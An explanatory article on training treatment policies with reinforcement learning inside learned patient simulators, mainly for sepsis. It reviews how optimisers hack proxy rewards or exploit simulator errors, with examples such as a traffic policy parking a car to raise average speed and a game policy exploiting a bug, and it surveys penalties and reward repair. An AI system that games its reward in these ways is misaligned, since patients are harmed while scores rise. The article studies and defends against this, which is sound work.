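# Optimising treatment policies inside learned patient simulators: wrong rewards, exploited model errors and safeguards

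## How a treatment policy is trained inside a learned patient simulator

A dynamic treatment regime is a set of rules that chooses each treatment from the patient's history so far. Doctors follow informal regimes every day when they start a drug, watch the response, and then raise the dose or stop. Researchers try to compute such rules from hospital records, often with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Because trial and error on sick people is unacceptable, some groups first fit a model of how patients change under treatment and then run the trials on the model. Papers call this learned patient simulator a world model or a digital twin.

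Much of the work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care teams treat the infection with antibiotics and support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little fluid or vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood, but too much fluid can fill the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off blood flow to the fingers or the gut. Doctors still disagree about how much of each to give a particular patient.

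### One patient, eighteen decisions

A hypothetical 64-year-old woman has pneumonia and sepsis. Her mean blood pressure is low, at 58 mmHg, and her lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, is high. Her Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score is 9, where higher scores mean worse organ failure. Every four hours, the team decides how much fluid and vasopressor to give her.

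Her *state* is the set of measurements that describes her at one of those moments, plus any summary the program keeps of her earlier course. The *treatment* is the pair of doses. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) sorts fluids and vasopressors each into "none" and four dose bands, which gives 25 possible pairs. The *transition model*, the core of the simulator, gives p(next state | state, treatment), the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the chosen doses. For this patient, it might give a 70% chance that a larger vasopressor dose lifts her pressure above 65 within four hours.

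The *reward* is a number for each step or outcome, say a large positive number if she survives and a small negative one whenever her SOFA score rises. A *policy*, written π, maps her state to a treatment, so a dynamic treatment regime is a policy. The optimiser searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the treatment, r the reward, and γ a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. This sum is the clinical utility that the optimiser maximises. Anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the search.

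Xu and colleagues follow each sepsis patient for at most 72 hours, from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it. In four-hour steps, this gives up to 18 decisions with 25 options each, or about 10²⁵ possible treatment sequences. Their dataset holds 21,233 patients, so it contains almost none of the sequences an optimiser could consider, and the simulator has to predict how patients would respond to the rest.

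### From records to the bedside

The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect records. Each hospital stay becomes a chain of states, treatments and next states. The clinicians' own choices of treatment make up the *behaviour policy*.
2. Fit the transition model to those chains, usually with a neural network, and check its predictions on stays that it did not see in training.
3. Write the reward.
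4. Optimise. Start a simulated patient from a recorded state, take the policy's treatment, draw the next state from the simulator, and continue for a set number of steps. Add up the rewards, shift the policy towards choices that came before high totals, and repeat many thousands of times.
5. Test. Since the new policy has treated nobody, researchers estimate how it would have performed from records made under the clinicians' policy. This is *off-policy evaluation*.
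6. Deploy, preferably in stages. Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025), in *Beyond Generative AI*, recommend small prospective pilots first, with explicit rules for when the system should abstain.

During the fourth step, the optimiser has no contact with real patients. It searches for a policy using only the simulator and the reward, and it treats both as correct even where they are wrong.

Treatment policies are trained in a simulator because learning by trial and error on real patients would endanger them. A program can lose a video game a million times while learning to win, but in intensive care each loss would be a person given a bad dose. Xu and colleagues call exploration on real patients ethically infeasible, and Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, say the same of trial and error in medicine generally.

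Researchers can also learn a policy directly from the records, without a simulator, which Xu and colleagues describe as the more common choice. They object that such a policy stays tied to what clinicians did and cannot try other courses of treatment. That is fair, but a simulator contains no information about treatment effects beyond what is in the records and its builders' assumptions. It can combine evidence across patients and carry it forward in time, but it is extrapolating when it predicts the result of a dose that clinicians never gave to similar patients. Fan and colleagues add that, without causal assumptions about why each patient got each treatment, even a well-fitted transition model describes only associations, and a simulation run may reflect how clinicians chose which patients to treat with a drug rather than the drug's effect.

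Builders also have to decide whether to use the simulator during treatment or only for training. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning with a model from learning in imagination. A planner queries the simulator at every decision. At noon it compares candidate dose sequences for our patient, and the team gives the first dose of the best one. At four o'clock, with new blood results, it searches again. A policy learned in imagination does all its searching during training. At noon it takes her state as input and returns a dose without needing the simulator.

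A hospital can check a fixed policy for safety before anyone uses it, by running it on thousands of old cases and looking for strange doses. A planner runs a new search each time it chooses a treatment, so a flaw in the simulator may show up only when an unusual patient leads the search to it. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can retain biases from simulated experience long after it has stopped using the simulator.

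### MedDreamer, a policy trained on imagined futures

MedDreamer, built by Xu and colleagues, is a fixed policy. Its simulator takes in measurements at the irregular times staff made them, along with the gaps between them, because a missing test can carry information about a patient. It compresses these into a latent state, a list of numbers with no direct clinical meaning, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the treatment. Separate parts of the network predict the reward and whether the stay ends, and reconstruct the measurements.

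Xu and colleagues train the simulator first, then train the policy in two phases. In the first phase, the policy learns from real patient histories that the simulator extends by ten steps. In the second, it learns from fifteen-step runs generated entirely by the simulator. The aim is to ground the policy in recorded care before it trains on simulated runs alone. The researchers applied this method to sepsis, using MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital, and to mechanical ventilation, using data on 21,595 patients from eICU, a multi-hospital database.

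The work reports large reductions in estimated mortality compared with clinicians. An earlier version gave relative reductions of 20.9% for sepsis and 16.0% for ventilation, while a later version gives absolute reductions of 11.19 and 5.83 percentage points. The later ventilation figure matches its table, where estimated mortality drops from 18.27% to 12.44%. The later sepsis figure does not match the table, which gives estimated mortality as 14.25% for the policy and between 22.12% and 24.77% for clinicians. That gap is about nine points and at most ten and a half.

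More importantly, the mortality figure is an estimate, because no patient received a dose from MedDreamer. Xu and colleagues computed the total reward that the policy would earn according to their learned reward model, then looked up the death rate associated with totals of that size. The figure therefore depends on both the simulator and the written goal. If the reward model overestimates the policy's reward, estimated mortality falls without any patient being healthier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the results depend on the accuracy of the learned reward function, and that there is no record of what would have happened under the other treatment.

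The same difficulty affects their evidence for the second phase. They started from real patients at the fifth step, simulated fifty steps ahead, and found that the total reward was well above the first-phase policy's. But the second phase trains the policy to score well in the same simulator, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would show the same improvement. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a simulator's estimate of a policy's performance is useful only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of that policy.

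Xu and colleagues also estimated the performance of first-phase policies from the clinicians' records, by reweighting, rather than from imagined runs. They varied the number of imagined steps, and the estimate was 4.75 with ten steps, 4.31 with thirty and 4.45 with fifty. They take this to mean that a moderate amount of imagination helps but more lets the policy drift from the true dynamics. The differences are small, but their direction is what one would expect if the simulator's errors accumulate.

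### How common such systems are

Qazi and colleagues sort medical simulators into four levels of capability. L1 systems forecast what happens next, and L2 systems make that forecast depend on the treatment. L3 systems simulate alternative futures side by side to support a decision. L4 systems plan or control, which for our patient would mean choosing the doses. Most of the work they reviewed is at L1 or L2, and L4 is rare. Models of health records are mostly at L1, since they predict the next event in a patient's file without treating the drug as something one could change. The review is short, with eleven works in its main table. Only two of those are on health records, and neither is MedDreamer.

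*World Models*, a general survey from June 2026, puts MedDreamer at L2 to L3. That seems low for a system whose whole output is a treatment policy, which suggests that reviewers do not yet apply the levels in the same way.

The medical reviews of 2026 agree that the field is small. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. The definition did not require planning, or even treatment as an input, so even fewer systems must choose treatments. They partly automated the screening and warn against treating the collection as exhaustive. The collection also relies on recent terminology, and several groups built simulators of sepsis or HIV years before anyone called them medical world models. The AI Clinician of 2018, a sepsis policy later heavily criticised, is part of that earlier work.

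Most current studies are retrospective, specific to one task or preclinical. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists MedDreamer among systems that optimise a policy, but describes the full loop, in which new observations update the simulator and a planner picks the next treatment, as closer to a goal than to clinical reality. The systems closest to this loop guide an ultrasound probe or a catheter, where the effect of an action, and any error in predicting it, appears on a screen almost immediately. When treating disease, the effects may be delayed and only partly observed, and the records also reflect clinicians' habits.

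### A wrong goal and a wrong simulator

Suppose the simulator is perfect and the reward counts only blood pressure. The optimiser finds that large vasopressor doses keep our patient's pressure in range. The simulator correctly predicts that these doses will also reduce the blood supply to her gut, but the reward has no term for the gut. The policy behaves as it did in training, and it harms her. *Reward misspecification* is the gap between the written reward and what patients and clinicians want. *Reward hacking* is improving on the written reward while doing worse on the intended goal.

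Now suppose the reward correctly weighs what she and her doctors care about, but the simulator has errors. The records may include only a few patients as sick as she is who got a high vasopressor dose and no fluid, and by chance most of them lived. The simulator therefore predicts recovery for that combination and the optimiser selects it, but she deteriorates when she is given it on the ward. This is *model exploitation*, in which a policy does better in the simulator but worse on real patients because the simulator's predictions are wrong.

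An optimiser tends to choose plans whose benefits the simulator overestimates, even when the simulator is right on average. Suppose twenty dosing plans would each give a patient a 75% chance of survival, and the simulator's predictions are off by up to five percentage points in either direction, with the errors averaging zero. The optimiser picks the plan with the highest prediction, which will be too high by close to five points, and so reports a survival chance of nearly 80% when the true chance is still 75%. A larger search or larger errors would widen the gap. Fan and colleagues describe this tendency as seeking out regions where the model is "wrong but optimistic". Good average accuracy on held-out patients is therefore weak reassurance, because the states the optimiser seeks out are not typical of those patients.

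Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish errors in the objective from a planner's exploitation of unsupported predictions, and the two problems have different remedies. More records and a better network can reduce the simulator's errors, but they don't fix a reward that leaves out the gut, and they may let the optimiser maximise that reward more efficiently. In principle, one could tell the two failures apart by treating real patients and adding up the reward as written. With reward hacking, the total is as high as the simulator predicted even though the patients are worse off, whereas with model exploitation the total falls short of the prediction.

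When a system learns to predict its own reward, as MedDreamer does, it is harder to tell a wrong goal (a bad reward formula) from a simulator error (a bad prediction of a good formula). Xu and colleagues trained DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that fits its simulator and policy together, on the same sepsis data and found that higher returns went with higher mortality. They attribute this to a mismatch between the learned reward and actual outcomes. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, and it does not settle whether the formula or the prediction was at fault.

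A *safety breach* is a treatment or patient state outside a stated clinical limit, whether or not the reward accounts for it. Suppose the hospital caps the vasopressor dose and requires a mean pressure of at least 65. A policy with the blood-pressure reward may exceed the cap because the reward does not penalise high doses. This breach comes from the reward, since the simulator's predictions were all correct. A policy with the right reward may withhold the drug because the simulator predicts a steady pressure of 70, but the patient's pressure then drops to 55. This breach comes from the simulator's error, and training did not reveal it because no simulated patient crossed the limit.

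So we cannot tell from a breach alone what caused it, and Wang and colleagues warn against automatically attributing it to the predictive model when the fault may lie in the safety cost or in how an action was carried out. A wrongly set pump can also break the limit. A policy can also do harm without any breach. If it gives our patient slightly too much fluid at each of her eighteen treatment decisions, every dose can stay within the permitted range and she can still spend days longer on a ventilator than she needed.

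## Writing the clinical goal as a reward

An optimiser ranks courses of treatment by a single number, but doctors usually have several goals. They want a patient to survive, keep her kidneys and fingers, and go home soon. Someone has to turn these goals into a formula before training starts. Most groups build it from survival, organ-failure scores, blood markers, length of stay or cost, and an optimiser can raise its score on any of these in ways that nobody intended.

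### What each reward pays for

The simplest reward is a positive number at the end if the patient lives, a negative number if she dies, and nothing in between. The AI Clinician used this form. It measures the outcome that matters most, but it is sparse. Our patient's eighteen treatment decisions produce one number, and the optimiser has to work out from thousands of other stays which of the eighteen mattered. The reward also treats all survivors alike, so a policy that saves her with so much vasopressor that she loses several fingers scores as well as one that sends her home intact. The definition of survival matters too, because if it means leaving hospital alive, a transfer to a hospice counts as a success. Discounting adds a small distortion, since with γ = 0.99 the penalty for a death after the eighteenth decision is only about 84% of the penalty for a death after the first.

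To give the optimiser feedback every four hours, many researchers reward falls in SOFA or lactate. Such a reward is dense, but it is based on a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the outcome. SOFA is an awkward proxy here because part of it records the treatment. Its cardiovascular component gives one point for a mean pressure below 70 mmHg without a vasopressor, but four points for a high dose of noradrenaline at any pressure. If the team starts our patient on a high dose, her SOFA score rises by three even as her pressure recovers. A policy rewarded for lowering SOFA can therefore earn more by leaving her pressure at 58 mmHg. Lactate has a related flaw, because adrenaline can raise it in tissues that have plenty of oxygen.

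A penalty for each day in intensive care encourages early discharge, even of patients who will be back within the week, because the simulated stay ends at discharge. Death also ends the stay, so under a daily penalty alone, a patient who dies on day two scores better than one who is discharged alive on day ten. The reward therefore also needs a penalty for death that outweighs the total daily penalty for any plausible stay. Replacing the daily penalty with a bonus for each stable hour doesn't help, because the policy then gains by keeping recovered patients in intensive care. A penalty on drug cost is easier to exploit, since the policy can minimise it by giving no drugs.

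Most published rewards are weighted sums of several such terms. The weights determine how much worsening in organ failure a given fall in lactate offsets, a trade-off that very few clinicians have ever had to quantify. For the outcome doctors fear most, the designer can raise the penalty until the optimiser avoids it, or remove it from the sum and impose a hard limit instead.

### A sepsis reward, term by term

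Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, gave each step the reward

r = −0.025 · 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] − 0.125 · (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 · tanh(lactate′ − lactate),

where the prime marks the value at the next step. At the end of the record they added 15 if the patient survived and subtracted 15 if she died.

The bracketed indicator equals one when its condition holds, so the policy loses 0.025 whenever the SOFA score is above zero and stays the same. This penalty is the same for a patient who stays at 2 as for one who stays at 20. The next term subtracts 0.125 for every point that SOFA rises and adds 0.125 for every point it falls. The lactate term works the same way, except that the tanh function flattens large changes, so the term can't add or subtract more than 2 in a single step. The 15 points at the end are there to make survival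 outweigh the other terms.

With lactate in its usual unit, mmol/L, a fall of one unit earns 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. SOFA, which runs from 0 to 24, would have to fall by about 12 points to earn as much. Between admission and outcome, then, the reward depends mostly on lactate, with a small correction for SOFA. Choosing 0.125 and 2 as the weights was a clinical judgement about the relative importance of the two measures, though perhaps one that some intensive-care doctors would accept.

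The flattening also makes it possible to gain reward without any net fall in lactate. Suppose lactate jumps by four units in one step and then falls by one unit in each of the next four. The jump loses about 2.0 points and the four falls gain about 6.1, a net gain of 4.1 in twenty hours. Three such cycles would fit into our patient's eighteen steps and gain 12.3 points, most of the bonus for surviving. To exploit this, a policy would need some way of driving lactate up, which makes the 15-point loss more likely. Raghu and colleagues also learned their policy directly from records, where such sequences must be rare, but an optimiser inside a simulator can search for them. A plain linear term would have removed the gain, apart from a trace due to discounting.

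There is no agreed replacement. The builders of one later simulator, the Sepsis World Model, tried three different rewards.

### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

The damage a flawed reward does is hard to measure on a ward because nobody has written down the true reward for comparison. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead worked in simulators and wrote both the true reward and its proxies themselves. They trained each policy on a proxy, then scored it on the reward they had defined as true.

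They sort flawed rewards into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong weights, as the sepsis reward above would if doctors cared more about SOFA than its weight implies. An *ontological* error uses a different measure for the same concept, such as lower lactate for recovery. An error of *scope* measures the right thing over too short a time or too small an area, such as counting survival only up to discharge.

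Pan and colleagues built nine proxies in four simulators: a road network with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, a COVID epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes.

| Simulator | What the proxy did | Kind of error | True reward fell in larger networks? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
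| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Used average speed in place of commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitored speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalised harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Left out political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gave smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
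| Riverraid | Penalised shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Used health risk in place of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, spanning two to four orders of magnitude, reasoning that a larger network can find more policies. In five of the nine cases, the larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt because the policy began to behave in a qualitatively different way past some size, which they call a phase transition. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Policies from small networks merged the car slowly onto the main road, which slowed the traffic a little. Policies from larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. The many drivers already on the main road no longer had to brake, so average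 speed rose, but the passengers behind the stopped car never arrived.

A team that tests a small policy, finds it sensible and then scales it up could miss such a change. The four cases marked "no" are only partly reassuring, because they cover only the effect of network size. When Pan and colleagues varied training time in Riverraid, the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did harm true reward, which rose at first and then fell as training went on.

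A policy can hack a proxy reward even when the proxy tracks the true goal closely. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two rewards and found hacking even where it was strongly positive. The correlation was lower in trained policies than in those at the start of training, but still high. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Similarly, SOFA predicts death under the treatments doctors already give, but this doesn't show that it is a good reward, because we don't know what will happen to the association when an optimiser chooses treatments to lower the score.

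The insulin case is the only clinical treatment problem among the nine. Every five minutes, the policy sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The proxy was a medical index of glycaemic risk, which reflects the chance of an acute episode of dangerously low blood sugar. Oddly, the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the total cost rose gradually with network size. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that for each visit they prevented.

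Many doctors would still prefer the larger network's policy. Pan and colleagues' result shows only that the policy did worse on the reward they treated as true, which reflects a poorer patient who would choose the cheapest plan. Such patients exist, but for a patient who has good insurance and is afraid of collapsing at work, the same policy is an improvement.

### Paying the policy to save insulin

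Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same diabetes simulator but swapped the roles of the two rewards. Their true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and their proxy puts the cost of insulin first. This is closer to what most people would fear from a badly written clinical goal.

They also tried to pin down what counts as reward hacking. If a policy turns out badly after optimisation, perhaps the reward never had anything to do with the goal, or perhaps the policy is merely mediocre, and neither seems to deserve the name. Their answer is to define hacking relative to a *base policy*, one that already behaves acceptably. A reward R̃ is a reasonable proxy for the true reward R if the two correlate, with some correlation ρ > 0, over the states and treatments that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ earns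 less true reward than the base policy does:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where J is the expected discounted sum of rewards (scaled by 1 − γ). In a hospital, the natural base is the clinicians' behaviour policy, and the test becomes whether patients do worse than they would have done under usual care.

For insulin, the base policy was a network trained to imitate a conventional feedback controller, which adjusts the dose according to how far glucose is from its target. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies on the cost proxy, with and without a penalty for straying from the base policy. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, in thousands, using the best penalty strength for each method. Values closer to zero are better.

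| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with doses kept close to the base policy's | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with visited states kept close | −54.7 |
| Proxy, with visited states and doses kept close together | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The policy trained on the proxy alone did about eight times worse than the controller it started from. Keeping its doses close to the controller's prevented this loss but brought no improvement. Keeping its pairs of states and doses close to the controller's recovered about 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, even though the policy was still optimising for cheap insulin.

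This happens because small differences in dose add up. The policy makes 288 dosing decisions a day. If it gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, every decision looks harmless compared with the base policy's choice in the same state. But glucose drifts upwards, and the patient eventually reaches states that the base policy's patients hardly ever reach. A penalty on doses compares the two policies only in the states the new policy reaches, so it does not penalise the new policy for reaching bad states.

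Laidlaw and colleagues use a small artificial example to prove that the problem is general. In medical terms, the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of choosing a treatment that permanently moves the patient from a good state to a bad one. A second policy has a 2% chance. The two policies are nearly identical at each step, but the difference accumulates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and almost all patients starting in the good state, patients spend half their discounted time in the bad state under the base policy and two-thirds under the second. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, the optimiser will switch to the second policy. For almost any penalty on differences between actions, one can construct a case in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls.

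Their alternative penalises differences in the *occupancy measure*, written μ_π(s, a), which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The policy maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base).

The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over what the new policy visits. It becomes very large when the new policy spends time where the base policy almost never goes.

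The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the base policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². A policy can gain at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) from the remainder by moving to different states and actions, so any further gain on the proxy must come from the true reward. For the same reason, the theory sets the penalty strength λ to the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − ρ²), since the policy needs less restraint when the proxy tracks the goal more closely.

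In practice nobody knows ρ, because finding it requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried a range of strengths and reported the best, which they could identify only because the experiment gave them the true reward. With the χ² penalty on states and doses, three of the seven strengths beat the base policy. The weakest gave −164.0 and the strongest −113.3, both worse than the base. The second result is odd, because the penalty is meant to pull the policy back towards the base. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart, and that estimate may have become unreliable. Still, none of the twenty-one settings that penalised doses alone beat the base policy, so the advantage of including states doesn't seem to be due to tuning.

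In sepsis, the records already show which states the clinicians' patients passed through, so a team could apply the same penalty. In a learned simulator, the penalty would also usefully favour states where the simulator has data. Laidlaw and colleagues are clear, though, that they were solving a different problem, since their simulator had a wrong reward but no gaps in coverage.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

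Staying near a base policy limits what the new policy can achieve, especially when the base is poor. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead correct the reward. They add a learned correction g to the human-written proxy R̃, so the working reward is R̃ + g.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, which need not be good. A judge then compares pairs of runs, one from each policy, and picks the better run in each pair. The method fits a new g to these choices and starts the next round. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the judge prefers run A to run B is σ(total reward of A − total reward of B), where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1.

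Many different corrections would fit the same answers, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two preferences. They want g to stay near zero where the original proxy already ranked a pair of runs correctly, and to lower the reward of the worse run, rather than raise that of the better one, where the proxy ranked them wrongly. They reason that people who write rewards mostly err by rewarding some bad behaviour too highly. The method still worked on the insulin proxy, which doesn't fit this pattern because it also penalises good care for being expensive.

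On the insulin task, with the same cost proxy, they compared the repair method with learning a reward from scratch, an earlier way of learning corrections, and combinations of these and the occupancy penalty. Over nine training runs, the repair method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of feedback, and no alternative significantly beat it once feedback had begun. It also outperformed its reference policy, which had learned to imitate a controller from only a handful of demonstrations.

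The repaired reward still worked when the researchers trained new policies on it for about as long as before, but when they trained for much longer, performance on the true reward deteriorated. This is probably because each round corrects only the faults that the current policy has exposed, and longer training exposes others. A team that adopts a repaired reward should therefore also set a fixed length of training, and ask for new comparisons if it wants to train further.

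A program, not doctors, generated these comparisons from the true reward, with some random error, at 1,521 per round. Each run in a pair was a third of a simulated episode, or nearly a week of glucose readings. At a minute per pair, one round would take a diabetes specialist about 25 hours. Doctors also get tired and disagree with each other, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier answers only on a toy task about watering tomatoes, where doubling the noise parameter made the results worse. The idea is attractive for medicine because doctors can often say which of two courses went better even when they couldn't write down a formula for it, but how many comparisons they would need to make is an open question.

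### What a hand-built simulator leaves out

All the insulin experiments above ran in a physiological simulator made of hand-written equations for how meals and insulin change glucose in a person with type 1 diabetes. Researchers trained and tested the policies in this same simulator, so its predictions are correct by definition within the experiment. When true reward falls, the cause is therefore the reward used in training. This separates reward errors from simulator errors, which is hard to do with a system like MedDreamer.

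It also means that the experiments probably understate the difficulty for a simulator learned from records. A policy under a faulty reward drifts into unusual states, where such a simulator's predictions are worst, so each error can amplify the other. The simulator's errors would also affect the repair method, because a clinician comparing two simulated courses may prefer a recovery that no real patient would have.

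Even hand-built simulators have faults that an optimiser can find. Pan and colleagues trained policies to survive in Riverraid without shooting. Some of these policies scored highly by exploiting a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running.

### Testing whether the weights decide the treatment

With some extra training, a team can find out how much the treatments depend on the parts of a clinical reward it was least sure about, although nobody can prove that the reward is right.

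1. Ask clinicians for a range for each weight instead of a single value. In the sepsis reward above, the SOFA weight might run from 0.125 up to 1.5, at which point one SOFA point is worth about as much as one mmol/L of lactate.
2. Write several versions of the reward across those ranges. Include some that swap a measure, such as SOFA for lactate, and some that widen the scope, such as survival to ninety days in place of survival to discharge.
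3. Retrain the policy on each version in the same simulator, with the network size and training time intended for the final system. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, to see how much policies differ when the reward does not.
4. Give every policy the same recorded patients and compare the doses. Then run each policy forward in the simulator and compare the states that its patients reach.
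5. If changing the reward alters the treatments clearly more than changing the seed does, treat it as a fault in the specification and go back to the clinicians.

The swapped measures in the second step are important because a test that varies only the weights could easily miss the more harmful errors. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, wrong weights reduced the larger networks' true reward in one of four cases, a wrong measure in three of four, and an error of scope in the only case tested. The researchers constructed these nine cases themselves, so the results can't establish how often each kind of error reduces true reward in general.

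If the test shows that our patient would get twice as much vasopressor under one plausible SOFA weight as under another, the team should show doctors both courses of treatment, with the expected blood pressure, lactate and complications of each, and ask which they would want and why. The doctors may well mention something that neither version of the reward contains. Averaging the two policies would hide the disagreement. The team also shouldn't choose the version with the better estimated mortality, because that estimate may depend on the same reward.

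Agreement between the policies is weaker evidence than disagreement. Pan and colleagues tested software detectors meant to pick out harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89% depending on the task, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Policies can also agree because all the rewards omit the same term, such as the one for the gut. Someone who knows what the doses do will then have to notice the omission.

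## Learning the simulator from patient records

Once a team has written the reward, it needs a simulator to predict how patients would respond to each dose. The simplest method is to count what happened to past patients. For each combination of patient state and treatment, called a *cell*, the program finds the recorded patients who were in that state and got that treatment, and calculates what fraction moved to each next state. Many groups instead use a neural network, which fits a smooth function across cells, but it learns from the same patients and can make many of the same errors.

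### Four survivors out of four

Suppose 400 patients in one state got the usual dose, and 280 of them survived. Another four in the same state got a rare dose, and all survived. A count-based simulator predicts 70% survival for the usual dose and 100% for the rare one, so the optimiser picks the rare dose.

Four patients are far too few to show that a dose always works. If true survival with the rare dose is 50%, all four patients survive with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A simulator can have thousands of cells, and among 200 rare cells like this one, about 12 would show 100% survival by chance.

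The optimiser chooses the rare dose whenever its simulated survival is above 70%, so three survivors out of four are enough, which happens by chance in another 25% of cells. Suppose there are 200 equally common states, each with a usual dose that saves 70% of patients and a rare dose that saves 50%. The optimiser switches to the rare dose in about 62 of them. In those states, the simulator predicts 80% survival on average, but actual survival is 50%. Over all 200 states, simulated survival rises from 70% to about 73%, while real survival falls to about 64%.

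This simulator seemed sound before the optimiser used it. Its errors averaged zero, since it underestimated the benefit of the rare dose as often as it overestimated it. Rare doses made up only 1% of the records, so these errors hardly affected its accuracy on held-out patients. They cause harm because the optimiser chooses the rare dose when the simulator overestimates its benefit, but not when it underestimates it.

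When treatment involves several decisions in a row, a false cure also affects states far from its own cell, because the optimiser values a state partly by what the patient can reach from it. If the false cure is in a state of severe shock, every course of treatment that leads there gains value. The policy may then choose a dose that lets our patient deteriorate into shock over one that keeps her stable, because the simulator wrongly predicts that treatment in that state is certain to cure her.

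A common precaution is to add a small number to every count. In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) added 0.01 to each count in their simulator of patients with low blood pressure to avoid probabilities of zero. In our example, this would lower the rare dose's predicted survival from 100% to 99.75%. Lowering it below 70% would require adding more than three imaginary survivors and as many imaginary deaths. Sharma and colleagues also barred any treatment that clinicians chose less than 3% of the time, which would exclude the rare dose. A penalty that grows as the number of patients shrinks would also exclude it.

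### Errors that come from the records

Bad luck in small samples fades as records accumulate, but other errors can persist however many patients a hospital adds.

Doctors choose doses partly for reasons they don't record. Suppose half the patients in a state are robust, with a 90% chance of surviving on either dose, and the other half are frail, with a 50% chance. A doctor at the bedside can tell which patients are frail, but this information isn't in the chart. If nearly everyone gets the usual dose and doctors try the unusual one only on robust patients, the records will show 70% survival for the usual dose and 90% for the other. The simulator then predicts that changing the dose will raise survival by 20 percentage points, when the change has no effect. This is called *confounding by indication*, and it can also make a drug look lethal because doctors keep it for the sickest patients.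 More records would make the estimate of the false difference more precise without making the difference smaller.

Coarse states mix unlike patients. Sharma and colleagues described each patient by blood pressure, oxygenation, consciousness and kidney function, with two or three categories for each, which gives 24 states. Mean pressure was either below 70 mmHg or not, so our patient at 58 would be put in the same blood pressure category as someone at 40. Their simulator also relied on the *Markov* assumption that the present state and treatment are enough to predict the next state. They tested this assumption and it failed. Among untreated patients in the healthiest state, the next blood pressure depended on whether they had been healthy or very sick one step earlier.

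Using finer states reduces mixing but leaves fewer patients in each cell. MedDreamer's sepsis data contain at most about 382,000 decisions. Dividing them among 750 states and 25 dose pairs would leave an average of about 20 decisions per cell. Clinicians use a few dose pairs far more often than the rest, so many cells would hold four patients or none. Finer states therefore create more of the cells that look good by chance and that an optimiser exploits.

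Time steps involve a similar choice. Suppose our patient's blood pressure falls to 50 at one o'clock, a nurse starts a vasopressor at twenty past, and the pressure is back at 70 by two. With four-hour steps, the average from noon to four may look acceptable and hide the fall that prompted the treatment. The simulator can also lose the order of events. If it pairs measurements and treatments from the same window, it treats some doses as responses to measurements taken afterwards. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, avoid this by pairing the patient's state at the end of one window with the treatment in the next.

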